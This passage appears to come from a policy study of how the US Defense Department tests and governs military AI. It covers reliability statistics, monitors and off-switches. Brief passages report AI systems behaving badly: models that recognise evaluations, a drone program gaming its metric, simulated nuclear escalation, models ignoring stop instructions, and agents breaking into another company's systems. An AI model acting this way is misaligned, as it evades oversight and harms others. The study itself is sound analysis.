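DoD issued its policy on autonomous weapons, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), nine years after the shootdowns. Scharre led the working group that drafted it (Scharre 2023). Its stated aim was to minimize the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended engagements. These include civilian harm beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. Stop Killer Robots' *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* described the policy as the first announcement by any country on fully autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's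 review of the same title (2013) counted DoD's recognition that such failures may occur as a positive element.

The directive defines failure broadly, as any real or perceived loss of the system's intended function, and the causes it lists include deliberate enemy action. The Federation of American Scientists quoted part of the list when DoD released the directive: human error, problems between people and machines, malfunctions, poor communications, coding errors, and enemy cyber attacks. The full list also includes jamming, spoofing, decoys, and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. The definition does not cover an American commander who deliberately aims a working weapon at the wrong people, which DoD left to the law of war.

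The directive applies to both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Hoadley and Lucas (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, a report by Congress's research service, quoted DoD's definition of the semi-autonomous kind as weapons intended to engage only targets "selected by a human operator". The main requirements for both kinds were:

- Developers had to verify and validate the hardware and software and carry out realistic developmental and operational tests. The weapon had to work as expected against enemies who adapt, and testers had to look for unexpected behavior that might emerge in complex surroundings.
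- After the initial operational tests, any change to the system required new checks that its critical safety features still worked. If the change gave the weapon new operating states, testers had to identify those too.
- A weapon had to complete its attack within the time the commander and operator intended. If it couldn't, it had to end the engagement or ask an operator for further input before continuing.
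- The operators' controls had to be easy for trained people to understand and had to report the system's status, with clear procedures for activating and deactivating its functions.

Developers also had to make sure a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned vehicle would not start choosing its own targets if it lost contact with its operator.

These rules address much of what went wrong with the Patriot, including the crews' poor grasp of the system's behavior. The directive does not cite the shootdowns, so the connection is only plausible. The rules also resemble the Board's later governable principle. For example, a loitering munition sent to find a radar within 30 minutes must not keep searching for an hour because it has found nothing. But DoD did not require operators to be able to recall every weapon after launch, or machines to detect their own misbehavior and shut down.

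Some autonomous weapons also needed approval from senior officials before development and again before use. DoD exempted operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or overwhelming attacks, provided the weapons don't target people. The Patriot, which best illustrated the danger, fits that description when it is protecting a base, so it would often have needed no senior approval, although the testing and interface rules still applied. DoD could waive the senior review, but not the legal review, in cases of urgent military need.

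The 2012 directive did not cover mines, unarmed vehicles or software for cyber operations. The Defense Innovation Board noted that these exclusions left out weapons that would otherwise fit the definition of autonomy, such as the Navy's CAPTOR, a sea mine that releases a torpedo when it detects a submarine. The Department of Defense replaced the directive with *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which kept the stated aim.

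The 2012 rules were far more specific than anything in the 2018 strategy, but they applied only to weapons and didn't tell testers how to run the required tests on software that learns.

### What the advisers said in 2016 and 2017

The Defense Science Board took up that problem in its *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016). It treated trust as the main obstacle to wider use of autonomous systems, because a commander has to decide whether to rely on one for a particular mission. The board said trust is hard to establish because machines don't sense or reason as people do, operators often can't see what a machine is doing or predict what it will do next, and some systems keep learning after testing ends. The board was concerned that people would trust machines too little or, like the Patriot crews, too much.

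The Defense Innovation Board quoted a 2016 study's main recommendation on testing, which was to "establish a new paradigm" covering the whole life of an autonomous system. The Board also cited the study's point that DoD had designed its testing processes and tools largely without AI in mind. The acquisition stages are designed for systems that are more or less finished when operational testing ends, and a learning system may not be.

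JASON, an independent group of scientists that has long advised the US government on defense, reached a similar view in its January 2017 report, *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence Relevant to DoD*. The group was impressed by deep learning, a kind of machine learning that uses large neural networks and had recently become much better at recognizing images and speech. But it found deep learning immature in what engineers call the "ilities", such as reliability, maintainability and how easily someone can find and fix a fault. It doubted that the usual verification and validation methods would work on these systems, and thought this could keep DoD from using them, especially in lethal weapons.

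JASON also dismissed warnings that AI threatened human existence, writing that most computer scientists considered such claims uninformed at best, since they rested on a small area of research into machines with general, human-like intelligence. Its advice thus focused DoD on the dependability of current systems rather than the possibility of highly capable machines with the wrong goals.

The Defense Science Board wanted DoD to use autonomy much faster and saw better testing as a way to do so, while JASON was more interested in whether engineers could rely on autonomy. Both agreed that DoD did not yet know how to test the technology, and RAND's researchers found that DoD's laboratories still had no solution in 2019.

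### Nuclear weapons and naval reactors

DoD had handled very dangerous technology before. The Defense Innovation Board cited "nuclear surety", the extra programs that govern nuclear weapons, and, at greater length, the Navy's nuclear-powered ships. These ships had traveled more than 162 million miles and built up over 6,900 reactor-years of operation. The Board reported that in more than five decades there had been no reactor accident on them and no release of radioactivity that damaged human health or marine life.

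Unlike ordinary system safety, surety covers deliberate acts by Americans as well as accidents. DoD's rules call for measures to prevent a nuclear explosion in an accident, to stop anyone from arming or launching a weapon by mistake or without authority, and to keep the weapon secure. Since 1968, designers have also had to keep the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion below one in a billion over a weapon's life in normal conditions, and below one in a million in an accident such as a fire. Engineers cannot run a billion trials to prove such figures, so they rely on parts whose physical behavior they understand, such as components that reliably fail in a fire and leave the weapon unable to detonate.

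The Board cited the Navy's nuclear reactors as evidence of a "culture of safety and precision" that DoD could build on. It did not claim that reactors and AI are alike, and said it was not proposing to apply AI to the nuclear enterprise. Its figures came from a 2017 factsheet by the Navy and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which run the reactor program.

The record of 6,900 reactor-years without an accident is impressive, but on its own it doesn't show that accidents are extremely unlikely. Even if every reactor had a one in 2,300 chance of an accident each year, there would be about a 5% probability of seeing none in that time. In a fleet of 100 reactors, that rate would mean an accident roughly every 23 years. People are confident in the reactors mostly because engineers can calculate how they will behave, the Navy uses a small number of designs, and its operators train for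 years on them.

The safety record also covers only the reactors, not the ships. The Navy lost the nuclear submarines *Thresher* in 1963 and *Scorpion* in 1968, with a total of 228 people aboard. Navy investigators thought that flooding had probably led the *Thresher*'s reactor to shut down, as it was designed to do in an emergency, and that the shutdown left the crew without the power they needed to surface.

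The naval reactor program is a useful model for organizing AI work. One office is responsible for the reactors from design to disposal, controls training, and can insist on its standards. DoD had nothing similar for AI in 2019, when the JAIC could not halt a military service's project. The comparison is much weaker as evidence that DoD could make AI reliable. Engineers have no theory that would let them calculate an image classifier's mistakes as they calculate the heat in a reactor core, and an enemy can change a classifier's input by painting a truck.

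## What does "reliable" require, and can testing show it?

Testing can show that an AI system seldom fails in the conditions the testers tried. It gives much weaker evidence about very rare failures, because the number of trials needed soon becomes impractical, and almost none about conditions the testers left out. The Defense Innovation Board recognized most of these limits in 2019, when it wrote that the usual methods were insufficient for some kinds of AI and that full testing of interacting systems might be impossible.

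### The Board's clause

The Defense Innovation Board proposed that DoD's AI systems should have "an explicit, well-defined domain of use" and that their "safety, security, and robustness" should be "tested and assured across their entire life cycle within that domain of use".

A domain of use covers both the tasks and the conditions for which engineers designed and tested a system. The Board didn't define this term or "robustness" in its appendix of definitions, so readers have to infer both meanings from the discussion in the supporting document. For a program that analyzes drone video, the domain might be finding cars and trucks in daylight, on dry ground, from 2,000 to 5,000 meters, with one model of camera. With the domain stated this way, testers know which conditions to cover, and a commander in a snowstorm knows that the test results don't apply.

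The clause does not forbid using a system outside its domain. The Board addressed this partly under its traceable principle, where it suggested keeping records of who used a system and for what purpose. It hoped these records would reduce "off-label use", the medical term for prescribing a drug for an unapproved purpose.

Safety, security and robustness overlap. A safe system avoids causing unintended harm, a secure one resists tampering, and a robust one keeps working when its inputs differ from what engineers expected. Dust on the camera lens is a robustness problem, while a pattern that an enemy paints on a truck to fool the classifier is a security problem. If either leads to a strike on a farmer, the system was also unsafe. The Board's concerns included adversarial images, distributional shift and "model inversion", in which an attacker uses a model's answers to reconstruct its training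 data.

Assurance is the whole case for relying on a system. It includes test measurements but can also draw on the system's design, its training data and the limits on how people use it. DoD could therefore argue that a mediocre classifier is acceptable because an analyst checks every result, although the Patriot crews' experience suggests examining closely how well the analyst checks.

The words "entire life cycle" matter because a system can become less reliable even if nobody changes it. A classifier that recognized every enemy truck in 2019 may miss many of them in 2022 if the enemy has since bought different types.

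How much assurance a system needs depends on the stakes. The Board wrote that all AI systems must be reliable, but it also suggested that if nobody's life, well-being or property is at risk, "perhaps less or even no assurance is required". That is sensible for software that sorts office mail. But the exception appears only in the supporting document, and its effect depends heavily on who decides that a system is low-risk. The principle came with no method for sorting uses by risk, and the Board asked the JAIC to develop one.

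### What DoD changed in 2020

DoD announced its own wording in February 2020, in the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, a press release.

| | Board's proposal, 2019 | DoD's version, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| What the principle covers | "AI systems" | "AI capabilities" |
| Scope of use | "explicit, well-defined domain of use" | "explicit, well-defined uses" |
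| Qualities to test | "safety, security, and robustness" | "safety, security, and effectiveness" |
| What DoD must do | "should be tested and assured" | "will be subject to testing and assurance" |
| Period | "entire life cycle" | "entire life-cycles" |

The most important change is from "robustness" to "effectiveness." Effectiveness was a standard term in operational testing, where it means roughly that a system does its job when ordinary troops use it. Robustness means that performance holds up when conditions change or an enemy interferes. The hypothetical program that beat tired analysts over a year but failed after heavy snow could count as effective without being robust. DoD's version does add something, since the Board's clause never explicitly required a system to be useful. Realistic operational tests should also include bad weather and a clever enemy, so a strict tester could recover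 much of what the Board meant, but a program office in a hurry would find it easier to report a good average.

"Uses" is also a looser term than "domain of use". A list of tasks could count as "well-defined uses" without mentioning weather, altitude or type of camera. DoD did not explain either change in its announcement, so it's unclear whether officials meant to weaken the requirement or just preferred familiar language.

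Neither version of the reliability principle sets an acceptable failure rate or a required level of confidence. DoD's change from "should" to "will" sounds firmer, but a capability can be "subject to testing" without having to pass.

CNAS's *Preparing the Military for a Role on an Artificial Intelligence Battlefield* (2019) explained the Board's clause to mean that a system should do what people programmed it to do, within the domain they programmed it for. This is a fair summary for ordinary software, but it fits machine learning less well because nobody writes down the rules that the software ends up following. It also sets too low a standard, since the Patriot that shot down the British Tornado was following its classification rules.

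### Why the Board thought AI was hard to test

The Defense Innovation Board began with DoD's long record of testing and saw no reason to exempt AI from testing. It then described several kinds of systems for which that record would be of limited help.

Some systems keep learning after they enter service, which engineers call online learning. The version troops use may therefore differ from the version testers approved. The Board concluded that engineers would have to verify such systems while they run, using built-in checks. It noted that this could have substantial policy implications for weapons, which need a legal review. A weapon that keeps learning may behave differently after lawyers approve it.

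Most deployed systems are "frozen", meaning that they stop learning before anyone uses them. The Board thought some verification of these systems was possible, though it would still take new techniques. A frozen image classifier will normally give the same answer to the same picture, so testers can repeat a test and compare results. But DoD also wanted to update models quickly with fresh data from the field, and each update produces a new model. If tired analysts correct a program's labels and engineers train the next version on those corrections, the analysts' mistakes become part of that version and of any other program trained on the same data. The Board wanted automatic checks on the data and on the choice of model to prevent such errors from building up.

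Testers also need to know the right answer, called "ground truth". They can usually find out whether a blurry shape was a truck. Scoring a program that predicts which road an enemy will ambush is much harder, because a commander who believes the prediction will take another road. The ambush may never happen, and nobody learns whether the program was right. The Board had decision aids like this in mind when it warned that there may be nothing to compare an output with.

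The Board added that designers can specify a system's goal wrongly. This is one of the few places where it discussed a machine that works well at the wrong task. Testing is poor at finding this fault because testers often score a system on the same measure that the designers trained it to improve. The hypothetical drone program that learned to point its camera where confirmations came easily would do very well on a test that counted confirmed targets. To catch the problem, a tester would have to measure something else, such as how many targets the program never looked for.

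The Board was most pessimistic about AI systems that interact. DoD planned to layer one AI product on another, and the Board wrote that testing every component in unpredictable surroundings "may in fact be impossible", because there are too many possible situations. If ten conditions, such as weather and altitude, affect a system and each can take five values, there are about 9.8 million combinations. Two interacting systems, each with ten conditions of its own, have about 95 trillion.

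Test designers have never tried every combination of conditions. They test a sample and assume that a machine that works under two similar sets of conditions also works under those in between. This is usually a good assumption for a truck engine, but adversarial images show that it can fail for neural networks. A difference too small for a person to notice can change the label a network gives an image.

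The Board proposed more simulation, new statistical designs for tests, better metrics, and red teams that adapt their attacks to what the system does. It also suggested testing systems already in service with made-up cases and writing down every assumption about the sensors, the data and the operating environment. It saw explainable AI as another possible way to verify systems. The Board presented all of these as areas for research rather than as methods DoD could already rely on.

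### How many clean trials are enough?

Suppose testers run a system *n* times and it never fails. If its true failure rate is *p*, the probability of that clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By the usual 95% standard, the highest failure rate still consistent with the record is the one that would produce it only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 in the rule of three comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 300 trials with no failures, testers can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. If the rate were exactly 1%, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 trials would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%.

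This is the "rule of three", which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Medical researchers use it when nobody in a drug trial suffers a side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for trials with more than 30 patients, and warns against concluding from zero events that a drug is harmless. The same arithmetic gives the earlier result that 6,900 accident-free reactor-years can't rule out an accident rate of one in 2,300 a year.

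| Failure rate to support | Clean trials needed | Time at 100 trials a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 3 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 month |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 10 months |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 82 years |

If testers see one failure, they need about 475 trials, rather than 300, to support the same claim of a failure rate below 1%. If engineers then fix the fault, the software is a new version and, strictly speaking, the count starts again.

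The engineers working on the driverless supply trucks described earlier estimated that the laser brake had cut the chance of a fatal collision to one in 5,000 over a truck's service life. Under the rule, supporting that figure with 95% confidence by testing alone would take about 15,000 truck lifetimes without a fatal collision, and the Army was buying 500 trucks. The engineers could instead stage the dangerous situation, a person on the road in thick dust. If each truck meets that situation ten times in its life, the brake can't fail more than once in 50,000 encounters, and supporting that rate would take 150,000 trials without a failure. In practice, much of the confidence would have to come from knowing how the brake works.

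The rule also holds only if the trials are independent and resemble real use. A drone camera recording 30 frames a second produces 9,000 images in five minutes, but if they all show the same truck in the same light, they are closer to one trial than to 9,000. Test reports that count each image as a trial can therefore make the evidence look far stronger than it is.

It is harder to ensure that tests resemble real use. Suppose a classifier gets 30,000 varied images right, all taken in clear weather. The testers can claim a failure rate below one in 10,000 for clear weather. If it snows on 5% of the days when troops use the program, and it gets half its answers wrong in snow, it will fail 2.5% of the time, which is 250 times the clear-weather limit. Testing another 30,000 clear-weather images would not have revealed this problem. This is the best argument for the Board's insistence on an explicit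 domain of use, because testers need one to know what conditions the trials should resemble.

### Failures too rare to measure

In 1993, Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical testing cannot establish the reliability of software on which lives depend, because the testing would take too long. Civil aviation, for example, aims to keep catastrophic failures rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, supporting that figure takes 3 billion hours of operation without a failure, which is about 340,000 years on one computer or 340 years on a thousand.

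Butler and Finelli considered two ways around this. They concluded that reliability growth models, which predict future failures from how quickly testers have been finding and fixing faults, also need too much testing. The other way is to have separate teams write several versions of the program, so that one can work when another fails. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours, and fail independently, both will fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But Butler and Finelli found the assumption of independence doubtful, and pointed out that experiments can't confirm it at such low rates because joint failures would be too rare to observe. The same doubt applies to two classifiers trained on similar pictures, since the same truck may well confuse both.

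Their paper predates modern machine learning, but its argument doesn't depend on how the software works. Other specialists have broadly agreed about the limit. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concluded that the levels anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest". Ashmore (2014), who worked at the British defense ministry's research laboratory, was more optimistic. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, he argued that software reliability can be measured in at least one meaningful case, though doing so is probably not practical in every case. He thought it worth doing where possible, because a project that merely follows a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

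How much these arguments matter to DoD in practice depends on how it uses the system. A program that picks out video clips for an analyst may be very helpful even if it makes one error in a hundred, and running 300 good trials is practical. Weapons and driverless vehicles are harder cases because they can kill people even at failure rates too low for any test program to detect. For them, DoD would have to rely heavily on measures other than trials, such as independent safeguards and tight limits on where the system operates.

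### MITRE's review of DoD's testing

The Defense Innovation Board asked the MITRE Corporation, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government, to assess how well DoD could test AI in 2019. MITRE's review, which appears in an appendix to the Board's supporting document, mainly concluded that DoD's infrastructure and processes were "not yet equipped" for testing AI across the whole organization.

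MITRE cited Butler and Finelli on how complex software becomes harder to test as reliability requirements rise. It expected AI to make this worse, because AI components depend on one another in ways that traditional software components do not. Live tests would not cover every unusual case troops might meet, so DoD would need better simulations to map the conditions in which a system can operate safely. DoD would also struggle to collect enough relevant data, because it doesn't control the places where it fights.

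The review compared DoD with companies such as Netflix and Amazon, which control their data from end to end and whose mistakes have minor consequences. These companies often run A/B tests, in which they give some customers a new model and compare the results with those of customers who keep the old one. MITRE warned that A/B testing with troops would expose them to unnecessary risk. It thought the self-driving car industry was a better source of lessons, because its systems can also kill people.

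MITRE found that DoD had focused its AI testing efforts mostly on programs that classify objects, such as Project Maven's, and assistants that give troops information and recommendations. Many other projects had few or no testing tools. DoD rates the maturity of technology from 1, for basic research, to 9, for equipment in operation. One office was funding test technology for AI from level 3 to level 6, but MITRE found no central DoD organization with a program dedicated to levels 1 to 3, where researchers would have to work out how to validate a learned model. Test teams also lacked the expertise of the people who build the models.

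MITRE's recommendations were mostly about funding and organization. It wanted central DoD offices to agree on who does what, fund the early science of AI testing, and build correctly labeled datasets for realistic military problems. It also wanted DoD to use commercial tools where they fit.

The review is useful because it identifies specific gaps, and it matches what DoD's laboratories told RAND's researchers in the same year. But MITRE described its analysis as preliminary and did not survey the armed services' own testing in any depth. It also did not say what DoD should do with an AI system that nobody can yet test, which was the most pressing question for anyone trying to apply the reliability principle.

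### Benchmarks and the pressure for speed

Two of the Board's twelve recommendations directly addressed measuring reliability. In recommendation 7, the Board asked DoD's research and engineering office to look into benchmarks for AI, including comparisons with human performance. Such comparisons are useful because no system is perfect. If trained analysts miss 5% of vehicles, a program that misses 3% may be an improvement.

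Comparing the program with human analysts can also mislead. Ten analysts tend to make different mistakes, so one may catch what another misses, but five hundred copies of the same program all miss the same vehicle. An enemy who discovers that weakness can exploit it wherever the program is used. A fair benchmark would need to measure how often errors happen together as well as how often they happen.

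In recommendation 8, the Board told DoD to improve its existing test procedures and build new infrastructure where necessary. It said the procedures should follow the testing guidelines in *Software Is Never Done* (McQuade, Murray and colleagues, 2019), the study of military software it had published in May 2019, six months before the principles. That study had very different priorities. Its first theme was that speed is the most important measure in managing software, and it argued that slow delivery is itself dangerous because it leaves troops without tools they need.

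In *Do's and Don'ts for Software*, an appendix to the study, the Defense Innovation Board (2019) told DoD to accept "70% solutions" within months and improve them every few weeks. The Board explained in a footnote that the 70% is notional and the point is to deliver something simple and useful quickly. It objected to the law that makes major programs finish initial operational testing before full production, saying that such testing "impedes rather than enhances" software development. It wanted Congress to let independent operational testers work in parallel with deployment, using automated tests where possible.

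The two documents conflict less than they seem to. The software study calls for more testing, starting earlier and continuing throughout a program's life, which is close to what "entire life cycle" requires. Fast delivery also lets engineers fix faults quickly or go back to the previous version. Deployment tests software under the exact conditions of its use, which test ranges can't do. For software that orders spare parts, learning from a few mistakes in service is probably better than spending two years on a plan.

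Reliability is hard to show by testing when a system's failures are rare and can't be undone. A team that releases a new version every week and runs 100 realistic trials a day gets 700 trials per version. If all of them are clean, they support a failure rate of no more than about one in 230. Automated simulations could run 30,000 trials overnight, but the result would depend on how closely the simulation matches real use. If testing happens during deployment, the troops and anyone near them are also test subjects.

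The Board acknowledged the problem in the same appendix, where it conceded that mistakes in consumer software have minor consequences and that this "is not always true for DoD systems". *Software Is Never Done* also stresses that different types of software need different treatment. But when the Board referred AI testers to that study, it did not say which advice should apply to a weapon. The principle and the study can give a weapons program conflicting instructions, even if both are right about office software.

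### Testing guidance and language models since 2023

DoD continued to look for ways to test faster and more efficiently, which is partly why it requested the Defense Science Board's *Report on Test and Evaluation* (2024).

Meanwhile, guidance on AI became much more detailed. The Air Force commissioned a National Academies study, *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems for the Department of the Air Force* (2023), which treated AI testing as something the service still had to build up and recommended putting a senior leader in charge of promoting it. In December 2024, DoD issued Manual 5000.101, on operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. A guidebook on developmental testing of AI-enabled systems followed in February 2025, so DoD had written guidance for both main types of testing. Testers can use this guidance to decide what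 to examine, but it doesn't reduce the number of trials they need.

Large language models, which generate text and can now carry out tasks, make failures harder to count. Often no single answer is right, so someone has to judge whether each reply was a failure. A model can also give different replies to the same question.

In January 2025, DoD described a test in which more than 200 clinicians and health analysts tried to find faults in three language models while using them to summarize medical notes and answer medical questions. They reported over 800 possible weaknesses and biases. These reports are good evidence of what can go wrong, but they can't show how often a doctor would get a bad summary, because the participants were looking for faults. To estimate that rate, DoD would need a random sample of ordinary use.

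Rivera and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had models play the leaders of eight fictional countries in a simulated crisis. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases one launched nuclear weapons. The study shows that this behavior can occur, but it gives little evidence of how often it would occur with a real military staff, and newer models may act differently.

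Agents, which carry out many steps without a person directing each one, take longer to test because each trial is a whole task. If a task takes an hour, 30,000 failure-free trials require about three and a half years of running time, though many copies can run at once.

A language model may also recognize that it is being tested. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models transcripts from both tests and real use. Given one of each, the best model would have rated the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human baseline. They did not study military systems, and recognizing a test doesn't prove that a model will behave differently in one. But if a model does behave better when it recognizes a test, trials without failures don't show how it will behave in real use, and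 running more of them won't fix that.

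## What does "governable" require of a system that acts unexpectedly?

The Defense Innovation Board's governable principle assumed that AI systems would fail and required engineers to plan for it. The Board wanted each system to detect trouble and allow a person or an automatic mechanism to stop it. Some of this, such as limiting how far a fault can spread, was already ordinary engineering in 2019. Other parts are still hard in 2026. Software often can't detect that it is operating outside the conditions it was designed for, and some recent AI models occasionally keep working after an authorized instruction to stop.

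### The Board's clause

The Defense Innovation Board proposed that engineers design AI systems to "fulfill their intended function" while giving them "the ability to detect and avoid unintended harm or disruption". The design should also allow "human or automated disengagement or deactivation" of deployed systems that show "unintended escalatory or other behavior".

A governable system must fulfill its intended function as well as avoid unintended harm. A drone that never leaves its hangar would therefore not qualify, even though it causes no unintended harm.

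Detecting harm and allowing a shutdown are separate requirements, and a system can meet one without the other. The driverless supply truck in the earlier example has a laser brake that detects people on the road, but a soldier who sees the truck heading for a collapsed bridge may have no way to stop it. A drone with a remote off switch but no self-monitoring has the opposite weakness, because a person has to notice the problem.

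The Board defined neither "disengagement" nor "deactivation". A workable distinction is that people disengage a system by taking it off its task or taking back control, and deactivate it by shutting it down. The difference matters for machines that can't safely stop. A drone shut down in flight falls, so ordering it home is usually better.

"Harm" has a broader meaning in the governable principle than in the equitable principle, where it means harm to people. In a footnote, the Defense Innovation Board extended it to include harm to DoD's technical infrastructure, its communications, and its ability to conduct operations or make decisions. A maintenance program that wrongly grounded half a helicopter fleet would therefore cause harm in this sense even if nobody got hurt.

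The word "escalatory" covers the "flash war" that the Board feared. Two patrol drones, neither faulty on its own, might each treat the other's evasive turn as a threat and respond more aggressively.

CNAS (2019) explained the principle as a need for fail-safes when an AI system acts unexpectedly. When DoD adopted its own wording in 2020, Lieutenant General Shanahan of the JAIC explained the principle more narrowly, saying "there has to be a way to disengage or deactivate" systems that show unintended behavior (PBS, *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war*). His explanation leaves out detection, which operators need in order to know when to deactivate a system.

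### Planning for failures nobody expects

The Defense Innovation Board started from the premise that AI systems "will fail to achieve their stated function" and may "fail in surprising ways". It thought this especially important for safety-critical systems that operate in open environments, where complex and changing surroundings give them many opportunities to fail. The premise also follows from the limits of testing. If testers can't rule out rare failures before a system enters service, someone has to be ready to deal with them afterwards.

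The Board's first suggestion was to write down the ways a system might fail in what it called an "ontology" of failures. Designers and users should both know what types of failure to expect, how many there might be and how much harm each could do. The Board's four examples of causes of failure appear below, with hypothetical cases from a program that finds vehicles in drone video.

| Cause of failure | Hypothetical case | Sign that might reveal it |
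|---|---|---|
| Attack or manipulation | The enemy paints a pattern on its trucks that makes the program ignore them | Analysts see trucks in the video that have no label |
| Influence that nobody modeled | Road salt changes how vehicles look in winter | Errors rise in one region and season |
| The system modifies itself | Overnight retraining makes the program worse at recognizing buses | New and old versions disagree about stored images |
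| People and machines working together | Analysts start approving labels without looking | Approval takes less time, and almost nobody rejects a label |

The list resembles the hazard list that DoD's safety engineers already wrote for every major system. It helps people respond quickly to failures they foresaw, but it won't include surprising ones, so DoD also needs safeguards that work when nobody knows the cause of a failure.

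The Board also recommended describing each system's safety-relevant characteristics, using a scheme from researchers at Cambridge University. The characteristics include how the system and its surroundings affect each other, how it interacts with other systems, and how well people can supervise it. Supervision matters because the Board accepted that people can't be "in the loop" all the time, given the cost and the number and speed of interactions.

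The Board's firmest statement, at the end of the discussion, is that DoD should not use a system if full deployment may lead to unintended harmful outcomes. This prohibition appears only in the supporting document. The Board didn't say how likely or how serious the harm would have to be, so a strict reading would forbid almost every weapon and vehicle.

### Recognizing that conditions have changed

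The Defense Innovation Board wanted higher-risk systems to detect when they had moved outside their intended domain of use. A system could then ask a human operator for guidance, which the Board called "reach-back", or halt. The Board considered this less important for low-risk uses of mature technology.

Some limits are easy to check. The drone video program described earlier can compare the clock and altimeter readings with the hours and altitudes in its domain. It is much harder to detect a change that no instrument measures, such as a new type of enemy vehicle. For that, engineers need a detector that estimates how much the input itself differs from the training data.

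Both responses also have drawbacks. Reach-back needs a working radio link and an operator with enough time to understand the problem, and the Patriot crews in 2003 did not have that time. Halting needs a safe way to stop. A supply truck can pull over on a quiet road, but stopping in a convoy under fire endangers everyone behind it.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose engineers build a monitor that watches a system for faults. It catches 99% of them and raises a false alarm in only 1% of sound missions. Faults occur in one mission in 10,000. In a million missions:

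- 100 missions have a fault. The monitor catches 99 and misses one.
- 999,900 missions are sound. The monitor raises a false alarm in 9,999 of them.

The monitor therefore raises 10,098 alarms, of which 99, or slightly less than one in 100, are real. If every alarm shuts the system down, DoD loses about 101 sound missions for each fault it stops.

Automatic shutdown is worthwhile if a fault does more than 101 times as much damage as abandoning a sound mission. For a supply truck that might kill someone, losing an hour on each of 101 deliveries could be justified, but for an air defense system, 101 needless shutdowns could leave a base exposed to attack.

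Reducing false alarms helps far more than catching the last 1% of faults:

| False alarms in sound missions | False alarms per million missions | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9,999 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 100 | 50% |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 10 | 91% |

Low false alarm rates are hard to demonstrate. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 fault-free missions without an alarm.

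A second, equally accurate and fully independent monitor would help more cheaply. If the system shut down only when both raised an alarm, about half the shutdowns would be justified, and the pair would miss about 2% of faults, up from 1% with one monitor. Independence is hard to achieve, as it is for programs written by separate teams.

Sending every alarm to a person avoids automatic shutdowns, but an operator who has investigated 100 false alarms is likely to pay less attention to the next one. It may work better for the system to slow down or ask for help at the first alarm, and stop completely only if a second check confirms the problem or the possible harm is severe.

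### Detectors in 2025

*Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), a doctoral thesis, defines out-of-distribution detection as identifying inputs that differ significantly from the training data. A detector gives each input a score, and researchers check how well the scores separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones.

Detectors of unfamiliar inputs are usually measured by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input scores as stranger than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC does not account for how rare unfamiliar inputs are, so a detector with an excellent AUROC can still produce mostly false alarms. *Epistemic Deep Learning* describes another measure, AUPRC, as particularly informative when unfamiliar inputs are rare, which makes it more relevant for a system that usually works.

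Several common out-of-distribution detectors do well on standard tests. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) started from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and gave the detectors various kinds of unfamiliar images. Their AUROC remained high, but their scores for different kinds of unfamiliar images overlapped heavily, and accuracy fell markedly when the researchers used the scores to identify which kind an image was.

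The cause of an unfamiliar input would matter to a military operator. Dust on the lens can be cleaned off, but a pattern painted to fool the classifier means that an enemy knows its weakness. A detector that reports only "unfamiliar" can justify a halt, but it doesn't give the operator enough information to decide what to do next.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) made a more basic criticism in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. Many detectors treat an input as unfamiliar if the classifier is uncertain about it, or if the classifier's internal representation of it is far from those of the training examples. Neither is the same as being unfamiliar. A classifier may be uncertain about a familiar truck half hidden behind a wall, or confidently label a new kind of vehicle as a known truck because the two look alike. Li and colleagues concluded that such methods can't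 eliminate these errors, even with larger models and more data.

These studies used ordinary image classifiers, so they don't give an error rate for any military system. Still, they give good reason to doubt that DoD could rely on a general-purpose detector to recognize every time a system leaves its domain. Simple checks on altitude, location and equipment are cruder, but engineers can verify them.

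### The delay before anyone notices

An off switch can't prevent harm that happens before anyone uses it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Fortune (2026) dated the attack from 9 to 13 July. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI did not realize that its own agents were responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

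OpenAI later admitted that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response" (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). This is one case, from a company rather than a military unit. But a capable developer missed what its own systems were doing for days, so DoD can't assume that an operator will notice unintended behavior in time to stop it.

### Isolation and graceful failure

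The Defense Innovation Board recommended isolation or graceful failure for complex systems and for groups of systems that work together. Isolation keeps one component's faults from spreading. A system fails gracefully if it loses some abilities but keeps the most important ones.

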